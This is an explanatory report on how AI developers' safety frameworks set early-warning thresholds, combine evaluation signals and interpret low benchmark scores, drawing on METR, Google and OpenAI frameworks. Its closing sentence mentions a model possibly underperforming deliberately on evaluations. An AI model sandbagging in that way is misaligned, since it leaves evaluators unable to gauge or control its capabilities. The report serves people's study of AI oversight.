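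METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models trail the most advanced ones, includes "early warning thresholds", benchmark scores below which the developer is confident that a model lacks a hazardous capability. The developer would also forecast when its models will cross the thresholds, and repeat its full tests every six months or whenever effective training computation has grown fourfold. METR left the threshold scores blank for each company to fill in.

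Google's alert thresholds are meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google's definition doesn't include a number, but the company says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. It may also raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Raising the threshold makes sense after a false alarm, but a company could also do it to dismiss a real warning. Google may choose the specific safeguards only once a model reaches the critical level, which would leave some of the warning time unused.

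OpenAI's framework classifies self-improvement capability as critical if either of two indicators is met. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Neither is a partial score, and both would appear late, but OpenAI also treats the lower "High" level as a point by which it must have made substantial progress on safeguards.

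The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models below the High threshold for self-improvement, but a reader can't tell from that whether the models were close to it.

OpenAI's Astra announcement in August 2026 is an example of an alert. The company based the announcement on preliminary evaluations, before it had finished testing the model. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the evidence had added urgency to its work on safeguards during training.

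Outside reviewers have found company rules vague more generally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave all twelve companies it scored less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that xAI was then the only company whose framework specified its benchmarks, but it hadn't decided which scores would trigger a response.

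### Combining signals

Suppose a developer has two signals whose errors are independent. Each catches 80% of models approaching the danger level and gives a false alarm on 10% of the others. The developer also has a fuller test that catches 95% and gives a false alarm on 2%.

| Rule for adding safeguards | Dangerous models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals agree | 64% | 1% |
| Either signal goes off | 96% | 19% |
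| Either signal goes off, and the fuller test confirms it | 91% | 0.4% |

Requiring both signals to go off before raising an alert makes sense when responses are expensive and the signals have different weaknesses, like those in Howe's experiment. However, it leads to more missed warnings and delays the alert until the slower signal goes off.

Acting on the earliest signal gives a developer the most time to respond. METR's template does this with benchmarks that take few resources to run, since exceeding any one of the limits triggers the fuller measures. Each added signal raises the false-alarm rate, so a developer with ten noisy benchmarks would be testing almost constantly.

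**Using a graded score to trigger fuller testing** is usually the best compromise. In the example, the developer runs the fuller, more expensive test on 19% of the safe models but adds unnecessary safeguards to very few. OpenAI similarly runs frequent automated tests and occasional expert "deep dives", but this arrangement doesn't specify what a partial score should trigger. Developers also have to include the fuller test in the preparation time. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and that tests of specific dangerous skills take up to a couple of weeks.

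If the signals come from the same runs, they will share errors, and combining them will help less than the table suggests.

### Why a low score is weaker evidence

Reaching a difficult milestone honestly shows that a model can do it, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test didn't bring it out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from ailabwatch, quotes OpenAI's framework as treating any one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound.

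Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is approaching the danger level. An alert goes off for only 60% of such models, because evaluators often fail to draw out their full ability, and for 5% of the others. If the alert goes off, the probability rises from 20% to 75%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 10%, so a developer that acts when the probability is 5% or higher would still need to run the fuller test.

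High scores can mislead too, but people can check a suspicious success by reading the transcript. A low score is harder to check because the transcript doesn't show what the model would have done with a better harness. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't generally rule out a harmful capability.

Developers use low scores as evidence of safety. Under METR's template, a model counts as safe to release with respect to catastrophic risk if it stays below every benchmark limit and has no special training on chemical or biological data. The Frontier Model Forum likewise accepts a model that scores consistently below one already judged safe. Relying on low scores is reasonable when the model is so far below the danger level that better elicitation couldn't plausibly close the gap, or when it clearly can't do a step that every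 route to harm requires. Near the danger level, a small error in the score can hide the fact that a model has crossed it. The Forum therefore suggests investigating unexpectedly low scores as well as high ones. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model may be underperforming deliberately, evaluators should overcome this or assume a cautious upper limit on what it can do.
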